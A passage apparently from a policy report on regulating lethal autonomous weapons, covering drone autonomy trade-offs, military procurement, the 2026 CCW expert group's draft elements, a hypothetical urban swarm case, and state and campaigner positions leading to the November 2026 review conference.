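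Requiring a human decision on each attack would give up only part of this saving. Suppose ten drones each search for 20 minutes. If people fly them by hand, the unit needs ten pilots. If software does the flying and searching, and a person spends one minute judging what each drone has found, the reviews take ten minutes in total. One person can do them all within the 20 minutes as long as the finds are spread out. If three drones find something in the same minute, two of them must wait while their targets drive away. A second reviewer would solve most of this problem, and the unit would still need only two people instead of ten.

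Software also saves time before the decision. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that the army's video-analysis program detects about 70% of enemy equipment in about 2.2 seconds. An army can keep that speed under any of the three options, because the program shows people what it finds and they decide what to do. The program misses about 30% of the equipment, which is a reason to keep analysts watching the video.

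With defined targets, one person can again launch as many drones as the unit owns, but work shifts from pilots to planners, who have to check the search area for civilians and keep that information up to date.

### What unrestricted weapons cost their owners

Opponents of restrictions usually count the enemy vehicles an army would fail to destroy. They should also count what goes wrong when the weapons have no limits, including harm to the army that uses them.

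The best-documented drawback is friendly fire. In the worst example, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in 2003. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri fired a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It targeted the cloud and hit the Missouri, though nobody died. The danger would be greater in a land war between armies with similar equipment. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, and a drone that hunts T-72s cannot distinguish one side's from the other's. Its commanders would have to keep their own tanks out of the whole search area or not use them in the battle.

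Autonomous drones also waste ammunition. A pilot who sees a burnt-out tank looks for another target, but the software may match the tank's outline and attack it again. If three in ten matches are wrecks or decoys, the army needs 43% more drones to destroy the same number of working tanks.

There is less evidence on escalation. No war is known to have started or spread because an autonomous weapon fired. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, but a single game is weak evidence. The nearest real case is the false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was mistaken. An automatic response would have left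 no time for that judgment. The risk is most serious between nuclear powers that patrol close to each other in peacetime, where one wrong shot could start a war. In Ukraine, where the two armies already fire at each other all day, one more strike on a tank would not escalate the war.

A state that uses these weapons could also lose public support. An Ipsos poll in 28 countries in late 2020, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found that 61% of people opposed their use. But opinions given in peacetime may change during a war. In an experiment published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when told that the weapons would protect their own troops or that other countries were developing them. No ally is known to have cut off aid because of an autonomous weapon, but a state that depends on foreign money and ammunition,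 as Ukraine does, has more to lose from a filmed massacre than Russia does.

Armed groups may eventually get the weapons too, as Heyns warned. The Islamic State was dropping grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq by 2017. The software for finding targets is now largely public. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a recognition program that anyone can download, and several Ukrainian companies build on free autopilot software. Export controls have not kept the parts from Russia. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components in Russian drones, and more than half came from companies based in the United States.

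There is no confirmed case of an armed group using a drone that picks its own targets. Each army that fields such drones makes a case more likely, because some will crash or fail to explode, leaving working examples on the ground. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks, though encryption protects the software for longer.

### What the major powers are buying

No government publishes a figure for weapons that select their own targets. The budgets and production numbers below include many drones that people fly, so they are a better guide to how fast an army could move to autonomous weapons than to how many it has.

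The United States plans to spend the most. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. For fiscal 2027, it requested more than $50 billion for its new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, most of which depends on Congress passing a separate bill. It also wants to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones by the end of 2027.

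China publishes a total defence budget, about 1.9 trillion yuan for 2026, but no separate figure for autonomous systems. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, its army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. In January 2026, state television reported that one soldier had supervised a swarm of more than 200 drones in a test. Neither the parade nor the report shows what the machines can do in battle or who would choose their targets.

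Russia is fielding large numbers of guided drones and, with the V2U, probably some autonomous ones. It plans for 130,000 large drones a year and a million drone specialists by 2030. Officials mostly describe these plans as civilian, but Bondar expects much of the investment to reach the army. The Strategist reports that new versions of the Molniya and the long-range Geran now use AI to recognise targets and steer to them.

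Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of mid-range ones each year, according to Axe. In 2024 the army began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about one in 200 of the drones built that year. By August 2026, according to Tsvok, more than 200 Ukrainian companies were developing AI drones, and more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use at the front. CSIS found in 2025 that people still decided whether to attack, and The Fourth Law told NPR in October 2026 that this was true of its drones.

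### Whether restraint only helps the rival

These programmes make many officers doubt that any state can safely hold back. The Strategist predicts that whichever side gains the greater lead in autonomous systems will have the advantage in the next phase of the war. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has warned that his country must master such weapons before 2027, when he expects fighting to need little or no human involvement.

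The earlier example supports part of this argument. Suppose two armies each send 100 drones after the other's trucks. Each army destroys 60 trucks if people choose all the targets, and up to 75 if drones that lose contact may choose their own.

| | The rival requires human decisions | The rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **An army requires human decisions** | It destroys 60 and loses 60 | It destroys 60 and loses 75 |
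| **An army does not** | It destroys 75 and loses 60 | It destroys 75 and loses 75 |

An army destroys 15 more trucks by dropping the requirement, whatever its rival does. A state that keeps the requirement while its rival drops it gives up those 15 hits and gets nothing in return. If both drop it, each destroys 15 more trucks and loses 15 more, so neither gains on the other, and civilians on both sides' roads face two fleets of drones that nobody can call back. If both keep it, they give up the same number of hits and their relative strength stays roughly the same.

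The numbers in the table are upper limits and include only trucks. If some of the extra strikes hit civilians, wrecks or the army's own vehicles, the real gain from dropping the requirement could be small. Restraint would then benefit the army that practises it, even if its rival did nothing in return. If 60 out of 100 drones lost contact early, however, the gain would be up to 45 trucks instead of 15, and few commanders at war would give that up unless their rival did too.

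Equal limits can weaken one side more than the other. Ukraine relies on machines to make up for a shortage of soldiers, so a rule that reduced what each drone could do would hurt Ukraine more than Russia, which could send more infantry. A smaller army has good reason to ask for exceptions, or for limits on soldiers and guns at the same time.

What the rival's weapon is for also matters. An army can defend against V2Us with interceptors, guns, nets and good camouflage, without having V2Us of its own. The Ukrainians have built faster interceptor drones with AI guidance to catch Russia's jet-powered drones, and a government that limited autonomous weapons to targeting incoming drones and missiles could still allow fully automatic interceptors. The rival's advantage is hardest to counter in attacks on moving targets far behind the front.

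If a rival cheats, a state that stopped all development might need years to catch up. A state that kept people in charge of each attack, or allowed only defined targets, could remove those limits within weeks because it would already have working software and trained crews. These two options are therefore less risky for the state that adopts them, but its rival will be slower to trust it, knowing how quickly it could remove the limits.

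## The draft international rules and how they combine the options

The set of elements that the GGE adopted in Geneva on 4 September 2026 combines parts of all three options: halting development, keeping a human decision and restricting targets. It is draft content for an international instrument, so it is not yet binding, but any treaty negotiated under the CCW will probably start from it.

### The two-tier approach

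Under the two-tier approach, states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Brazil endorsed it on 31 August on behalf of 39 CCW parties, according to a UN transcript, and the African Group also wanted to combine prohibitions with restrictions.

The first tier is a partial halt. It prohibits the use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but a government could still develop and stockpile them. The second tier requires people to exercise judgement and control over all other autonomous weapons, for example through limits on targets, time and area.

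Neither tier requires a person to approve each attack, because the text does not cover weapons that need such approval. An army that finds the second tier burdensome can buy those weapons instead, so the text, like the American directive, gives armies a mild incentive to keep people in charge of weapon release.

The same weapon can move between tiers, because the text also prohibits using a weapon when its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The truck-hunting drone could be prohibited over a highway but only regulated over the desert, and its own government would decide which rule applied.

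### What the set of elements contains

The prohibitions begin at paragraph 31. In the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, they covered:

- weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason
- weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit
- attacks aimed at civilians or civilian objects

As control measures, the December draft called for a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations, and for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly by itself, and people should be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" it should destroy or disable itself.

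In the final week, the text still contained the limits on area, duration, scale and target types, as Singapore noted in a debate transcribed by the United Nations (2026). Human Rights Watch does not list them among the later deletions. The text sets no figures, so a commander can comply by setting a limit of 20 minutes or 20 hours.

The December draft used the phrase "human judgement and control", but by the final session the order had changed. The United Kingdom supported "control and human judgment", and Türkiye and the chair used the same order in September. With this order, "human" describes only the judgement. The United Kingdom argued that people exercise judgement, while states put measures of control in place over their systems. On that reading, a timer or a software boundary counts as control even if nobody can intervene after launch. The United States had refused "human control"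 in March, so it may also have found the new order easier to accept.

The December draft asked states to review weapons, run realistic simulations, train operators and reduce bias in the data and in how far people trust the machine. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). The draft's measures rested on a requirement that states ensure the people responsible understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. The chair later weakened this requirement, explaining on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would require only that these things can be understood. An army could arguably meet that standard with a clear manual, even if the operator had not read it.

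Under the accountability paragraphs, responsibility stays with people and states. The December draft also required "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. The chair shortened this requirement in September so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. Even the longer version left investigations to the state whose army had fired. It did not mention logs, outside inspectors or the publication of findings.

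### What changed between December and September

The parties had agreed only provisionally on the wording of the December draft, so any of them could reopen any sentence until everything was agreed. The chair circulated a new version on 5 June, turned it into a draft report on 7 July and offered further suggestions on 11 August. The final session opened on 31 August with 30 hours of meeting time left. Delegations had not finished by the evening of 4 September, and the chair proposed to "stop the clock". The report is officially dated 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

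| Provision | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Using weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Prohibited | Kept |
| Manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them | States "shall refrain", except for training and countermeasures | Dropped |
| Permitted targets | Only "military objects" | Dropped |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | Dropped |
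| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Dropped |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not named, but users should be able to anticipate effects "adequately" | Dropped, after the July draft had named all four |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must", in line with their own obligations |
| Law that human judgement and control must serve | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch; the law applicable in armed conflict, according to the chair |

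The most important deletion was the clause on manufacturing and transfer, because it would have applied before anyone used the weapon. It would have let states keep only the minimum number of these weapons needed for training and for developing countermeasures, and required states to destroy them afterwards. The chair removed the clause on 3 September. According to a UN transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. He suggested that states could return to the subject in future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia, which worries about weapons being diverted to other users, wanted the text to address transfers.

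The limit to military objects was already gone from the July draft, on which the ICRC commented in August. The record does not show who wanted it removed.

The four technical terms stayed in the draft until the last two days. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in IHL, and tried to keep them by adding explanations. The adopted text has none of them. Their removal matters most for weapons based on machine learning. Under a predictability requirement, a reviewer would have had grounds to reject a drone that behaves differently in two identical tests. Now the reviewer has to show that nobody can understand the drone's effects, which is harder.

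Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, but does not say which state opposed which phrase. Austria complained a week later that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States had said on 3 September that its general approach was to seek a text that stated legal principles accurately and clearly marked anything that was not already law. That would explain objections to terms such as explainability, which IHL treaties do not use.

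### Prohibiting what is already unlawful

The ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL is close to circular, because it forbids the use of weapons that nobody could use lawfully. A government that agrees its weapon cannot comply is already barred from using it, and one that disagrees will say that the ban does not apply.

The second prohibition is more useful. Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects "cannot be limited" as it requires. The draft adds that the user must also be able to anticipate those effects, which the protocol only implies. Under the new wording, a commander who happened to hit only tanks with an unpredictable weapon would have no defence. The ICRC values this paragraph because it puts the rule against indiscriminate attacks into practical terms. The standard does not require perfect foresight, however. A UN transcript of the final session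 records one delegation defending the word "anticipated" in the control measures on the ground that IHL requires a judgement about the future, not "perfect prediction".

France gave the main reason for restating the law when it said the group's task was to specify how IHL applies to a particular class of weapons. Few officers could work out from the general rule on precautions that they should limit how long a drone searches, but they could learn this from a text that lists time limits. Austria added that states need a common reading because many different national interpretations could undermine the law. A shared text would also make it easier to criticise an army, since critics could quote a sentence that its government had accepted.

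The restatement brings these benefits only if its wording is definite. Switzerland wanted the text to preserve existing obligations without "weakening, qualifying, or interpreting them". That protects the law from bad drafting, but a text that does not interpret the law cannot settle the main disputes, such as the one between the United States and the ICRC over whether a commander's judgement at launch is enough.

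Türkiye went further in a statement shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. It said the set of elements does not create new legal obligations or change existing ones. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as reflecting duties that each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it said accepting the wording did not mean accepting it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It also said the text should not affect legitimate research and industry or require anyone to share source code or training data.

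Under this reading, some paragraphs would have no effect on some states. The text's "must" on legal reviews looks stronger than the "should" used in December. But the clearest duty to conduct reviews comes from Article 36 of the protocol, which does not bind Türkiye. If "must" only restates existing duties, the paragraph adds nothing for states in the protocol and may require nothing of those outside it. One state's statement does not decide what a future treaty would mean, but it shows how a government could vote for the text without changing what it does.

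Much of what is new in the text, such as measures for testing software and countering automation bias, began as recommendations. The December draft introduced these measures with "should" and applied them "in addition to" states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the group to delete "in addition to" because the campaign wanted the measures to be requirements. The firmest language therefore tends to appear where the law already exists. An army that obeyed only the prohibitions would have to do little that IHL does not already demand, but following every recommendation would change its practices considerably.

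Several delegations proposed prohibitions that would clearly have added to the law, but the group adopted none of them. Sri Lanka wanted an explicit ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which the ICRC also supports. The Holy See also proposed banning autonomous weapons whose use "can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life". That would have been much stricter than the proportionality rule, which forbids only excessive harm.

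### A swarm sent to find armed men in a town

Suppose insurgents hold a town where most residents have stayed. An army launches 30 small drones, each with one explosive charge, to find and attack people carrying rifles. The drones share sensor data, so when one detects a gunman, a closer one can attack. The commander restricts them to the town centre for 40 minutes, and nobody approves the individual strikes.

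The text applies to the swarm, although the army might argue that paragraph 25 excludes it. That paragraph leaves out systems whose users have determined a "specific group of targets". The chair recorded on 4 September that this means a group the personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A category within which the weapon picks its own targets does not count, so "armed men in the town centre" keeps the swarm inside the definition. The army would have a better argument if it sent the drones after 12 gunmen whom a pilot had just watched enter a courtyard. IHL would still govern that attack because, as France pointed out, it applies to all systems outside the definition.

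The table shows how each provision would affect the swarm, with the control measures in their December wording.

| Provision | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|
| No weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Probably none, because the army could use the swarm lawfully somewhere else |
| No weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit | Should stop the attack, but the commander makes the assessment |
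| No attacks aimed at civilians | Stops it only if the army knowingly targets civilians, for example all adult men |
| Proportionality and precautions | Depends on the commander's estimate of civilian harm and of the alternatives |
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | A burden, because the commander chooses the limits |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | A burden, because the army has to fit the mechanism |
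| Legal review, testing and training | A delay, unless the army's own reviewers object |
| Accountability | None before the attack, and an internal investigation afterwards |

Only the second prohibition has a real chance of stopping the attack as planned. To see why, suppose 60 insurgents with rifles are visible, along with 15 police officers and shop guards who carry rifles but take no part in the fighting. Another 5,000 people are outdoors without weapons. The software recognises every rifle, but for 0.5% of the unarmed people it mistakes an object such as a broom or a length of pipe for one. That makes 25 false matches, so only 60 of the 100 people who match are lawful targets. If the 30 drones strike matches at random, they will hit about 12 people whom the law protects, in addition to any bystanders.

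Better recognition would solve only part of the problem. Even with no false matches, 15 of the 75 people with rifles would still be police officers and guards, and about six of the 30 strikes would hit them. The software also cannot tell which insurgents are about to surrender. A commander who knows these figures cannot honestly say that the swarm's effects are limited as IHL requires.

The commander may have different figures, though. Intelligence officers might report that the police have fled, that nearly all civilians are indoors and that anyone with a rifle is therefore an insurgent. On those assumptions, almost every match is a lawful target, and the commander could approve the attack in good faith. The text does not specify an acceptable error rate, how recent the intelligence must be or who should check the estimate, so a mistake may be discovered only after residents have been harmed.

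The control measures would limit the attack but not prevent it. The army could meet the limits on target type, area and number of attacks by specifying "people carrying rifles", the town centre, and 30 drones with one charge each, which can make no more than 30 attacks. Because the December wording says "and/or", the army could choose drones that destroy themselves after 40 minutes but that nobody can recall if residents start running into the streets. The rule on mission parameters would stop the swarm from extending its own search area, but it probably would not stop the drones from dividing the targets among themselves, since Türkiye reads it as permitting autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised.

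Some of the clauses left out of the adopted text would have made it easier to prohibit the swarm. The December limit on targets would have ruled out the attack, if states had followed it, because a person is not a military object. The ICRC's proposed ban would have prohibited the swarm regardless of how good the software was or what the commander believed about the town. The deleted clause on manufacturing would have made no difference, because the army could still point to an isolated mountain camp where the swarm might be lawful.

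## Where states and campaigners stand

Governments disagree about which autonomous weapons to prohibit or restrict, and separately about whether the rules should be legally binding. China says it could accept a treaty, but the ban it has proposed would affect few real weapons. The United Kingdom wants people to stay involved whenever its forces use such weapons, but it has opposed writing that into a treaty. A government that supports a treaty might therefore still refuse to give up the swarm sent into the town.

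### What governments want

No major military power wants to halt the development of all autonomous weapons or to require a person to approve each attack. Some smaller states no longer seek a broad ban either. Austria and Brazil were among the 30 governments that Human Rights Watch counted in 2020 as calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and both now lead the push for a two-tier treaty.

| Government | Rules it favours | Legal form it accepts | Weapons it makes or buys |
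|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National controls and human judgement | Non-binding | Phalanx, large drone programmes |
| Russia | Existing IHL | No new treaty | V2U and Molniya drones |
| India | Existing IHL | Calls a treaty premature | Harpy, bought from Israel |
| Israel | Existing IHL and human judgement | Non-binding | Harpy |
| United Kingdom | Human involvement suited to the context | Non-binding | Phalanx, Brimstone missile |
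| China | A ban on weapons with five features | Open to a treaty | Drone swarms |
| Ukraine | Unclear | Open to a treaty | AI-guided drones |
| France and Germany | Two-tier approach | Signed a call for treaty talks | BONUS and SMArt shells |
| Austria, Brazil and five partners | Two-tier approach | Treaty | None is a leading producer |

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the conference documents, compares a US working paper of 4 November 2026 with the rival proposals. In the paper, the United States argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. A treaty clause on software could indeed be out of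 date within a few years, but a treaty can put its technical details in an annex that is easier to amend, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A non-binding text would also leave the Pentagon free to buy the weapons it wants under its own directive.

Russia maintains that IHL already governs these weapons. Jurist reports that at the November conference Russia also cited an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Russia has an interest in this position because a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would cover its V2U, which searches for people as well as vehicles.

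Israel, which makes the Harpy, and India, which has bought it, both consider existing law adequate. Israel adds that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise. India says a treaty would be premature. It has also objected to moving the subject to the General Assembly, where it would lose the power it has in the CCW to block a text. India's neighbour Pakistan has wanted a ban since 2013.

The British government also argues that existing law is sufficient, although it says it does not intend to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. Its Brimstone missile can search for armoured vehicles with its own radar, so a treaty that limited target types, areas and search times would probably let Britain keep it. Britain therefore seems to object more to being bound by the rules than to losing a particular weapon.

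The evidence on France and Germany conflicts. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) summarises Guardian reporting that both joined 50 states on 22 October in calling for a strict negotiating mandate. A month later, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the Guardian listed both among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. The October appeal is better evidence of their policy because they signed it. They may have accepted weaker wording in the last hours to save the talks, or the later list may reflect their older preference, since they proposed a political declaration in 2017. Neither would have to give up much under a two-tier treaty, since even the ICRC's proposed limits would probably allow their artillery shells, which search only briefly for armoured vehicles.

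Ukraine abstained in the General Assembly's 2024 vote. At the 2026 conference, according to Bot Mutiny, it was among the countries that supported a new protocol or said they were willing to accept one. A ban on weapons that hunt people would protect Ukrainians from the V2U if Russia obeyed it, but if Ukraine joined and Russia did not, Ukraine would give up an option in the middle of a war. Ukraine gives up little by supporting negotiations, because its drones still attack targets that people have chosen.

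Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama lead the call for a treaty. Brazil's delegate told the conference that these weapons are "already in use" and that "we are late" in writing rules for them. Critics can fairly say that the choice is easier for these seven states because they would give up few weapons of their own. But states that cannot match the major powers' weapons have good reason to want legal protection from them. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, submitted a paper urging a binding instrument, although India is a member.

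Japan and several other American allies take a middle position. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons without any human involvement. It wanted "effective rules" rather than binding ones, and insisted that every state with the advanced technology should take part. 日本時事新聞 argues that this position makes sense for Japan because a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but not those neighbours. The same reasoning appeals to South Korea and to countries on Russia's border.

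### China's five features

In April 2018 China told the GGE that it supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The announcement attracted attention because no other permanent member of the Security Council had said anything similar. Chinese diplomats then clarified that the ban would cover only use and would still allow development.

China also defined the weapons very narrowly. In a working paper that year, it listed five characteristics, and in 2022 it used them to describe the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons that it said states should prohibit. On the natural reading, a weapon must have all five to fit the definition. The table applies them to the Harpy and the truck-hunting drone.

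| Characteristic | Harpy | Truck-hunting drone after jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Carries a lethal payload | Yes | Yes |
| Has no human control during the entire task | Arguable, since people set the area and target library | Arguable, since people chose the area and profile |
| Nobody can stop it once it starts | Depends on the version | Yes |
| Kills regardless of conditions, situation and target | No, it attacks radars | No, it attacks vehicles that match |
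| Learns by itself and develops beyond human expectations | No | No, if its software is frozen |

Neither weapon qualifies, and the V2U probably does not either. Some V2Us have no radio link, so nobody can stop them, but they search for particular kinds of target and there is no evidence that they learn new behaviour in flight. The fourth characteristic also makes the ban almost redundant, because IHL already prohibits a weapon that kills regardless of its target. Armed forces would also have little reason to want such a weapon, since it could attack their own troops.

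China's criteria for "acceptable" weapons are much stricter than the ban. These weapons must comply with IHL and always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The truck-hunting drone fails to meet these criteria once jamming cuts its link, but it does not have all five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. The Chinese paper leaves open what should happen to weapons in neither category. China would have one of the strictest positions of any major power if it agreed that every weapon outside the acceptable category was illegal. But if it would prohibit only weapons with all five characteristics, it could sign the treaty and keep everything it is known to be building, including its drone swarms.

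At the November 2026 conference, China was among the states that supported a new protocol or said they could accept one, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny. Three weeks earlier, it had abstained on a UN resolution urging negotiations. In September, China had also let the GGE adopt a far broader definition, which would cover the Harpy and the drone. But that definition determines which weapons a treaty would address, and states could return to the five characteristics when they negotiate which of those weapons to prohibit. China's support for a treaty would mean more if China named an existing weapon it would give up.

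### What the campaigners would ban

None of the four best-known campaign organisations now asks for a ban on every autonomous weapon, though many people think campaigners want one because of the name Stop Killer Robots and the early campaign for a pre-emptive ban. The ICRC expressly rules out a total ban in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) and asks states to outlaw only the worst kinds.

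| Organisation | Would ban | Would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | Weapons that target people, and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control | Other autonomous weapons, under meaningful human control |
| Human Rights Watch | The same two groups | Other autonomous weapons, with binding duties to keep control |
| Article 36 | Weapons that target people, and weapons too complex or unpredictable to control | Weapons that attack objects, with limits on target profile, area and time |
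| ICRC | Weapons that target people, and unpredictable weapons | Weapons that attack military objectives by nature, with limits on area, duration, scale and setting |

All four would let a navy keep a Phalanx gun that shoots down missiles, and all four would prohibit the swarm that looks for people with rifles. They differ on cases such as a loitering munition that searches for radars for nine hours while out of contact with its user. The ICRC would permit it to attack military radars if the army could predict its effects and limited the area and duration of the search enough. Stop Killer Robots would ask whether the user still had meaningful control after nine hours, and might want the munition banned even if its software were perfectly predictable.

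The organisations also have different roles. Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch and Article 36 helped to found, is a coalition that lobbies governments. The ICRC is not a member. It has to keep working with every army in a war, so it bases its case mainly on the law. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition warns that the Geneva talks have focused so much on legal compliance that they risk neglecting human control over force more generally. For instance, a police force could use the same weapons outside a war, where IHL does not apply.

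The tactics of the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots differ less than they once did. Neither was satisfied with the GGE's text, but both thought it good enough to start negotiations and planned to press for the anti-personnel ban later. This made it easier for governments to support talks, but if negotiators never add the ban, campaigners will have helped to produce a treaty that permits the weapons they object to most.

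### The General Assembly votes

The General Assembly has dealt with the subject every year since 2023. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all UN members, considers each resolution before it goes to the full Assembly, or plenary, usually in December.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
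| Plenary, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Plenary, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Plenary, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
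| Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The vote totals have barely changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In 2024 it arranged two days of consultations in New York, and in 2025 it urged the GGE to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations. The 2026 draft called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument, 日本時事新聞 reports. Keeping more than 160 votes for a stronger text suggests that support has deepened.

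The opposition has also grown more powerful. The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against them from 2025, after the change of administration. Israel moved from abstaining to voting against. India voted against the 2023 resolution but has not voted against one since.

A vote for these resolutions does not commit a government to a treaty, as the votes of Britain and Japan in the early years show. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Just over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, and 66 of those were parties to the CCW. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A government that is open to talks may still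 reject the result, so the lower figures are a better guide to how many would take part in drafting.

### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, with Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni as chair. Its main task on autonomous weapons was to decide what should follow the GGE's set of elements. 日本時事新聞 sets out the proposals before the delegations.

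| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five partners | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

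The seven states argued that delegations should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations rather than repeat the same discussion. Under the American plan, the group would have reported to the next review conference in 2031. Bonnie Docherty, an adviser at Human Rights Watch who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

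*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on the first day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working, which is the purpose of a review conference. They also failed to agree on the opening part of a final declaration. Procedural problems had also affected the parties' 2025 annual meeting, which lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

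The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that by Friday evening the talks had run past their deadline and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. Another dispute broke out on the last day over the exclusion of several countries that had not joined the CCW, and Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

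The adopted mandate requires the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". An agreement to negotiate a protocol would have made a treaty the goal, whereas an instrument could be a set of guidelines. The group will consider how existing IHL applies, which measures would help armies follow it, and whether states need to codify and develop the law. It will then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

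The GGE will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the meeting of the parties, which runs from 10 to 12 November. The group will meet for another ten days in 2028 before reporting to that year's meeting of the parties. The conference also agreed to add one full-time post to the convention's small support staff.

Most accounts mainly blame Russia for the outcome. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were filibustering and not acting in good faith, while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. But the United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to a Swissinfo report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Under consensus rules, one state's open objection can spare other opponents from having to state theirs. If Russia had given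 way, the United States might have had to block the mandate itself.

Nations at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to hold more talks, which the Swiss foreign ministry called a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

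The treaty mandate collapsed, but the talks continue, with a new task and dates for the next meetings. The new task goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument, because the group must now write the instrument itself and take a position on its legal force. But the parties gained no protection against another veto. Russia can object in the GGE in 2028, or later when the parties meet to consider the group's report.

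### Choosing a forum

Supporters of a treaty can wait for the GGE's report or start work elsewhere. They have four routes and can pursue more than one at once.

| Route | How states agree | Main gain | Main loss when major powers stay out |
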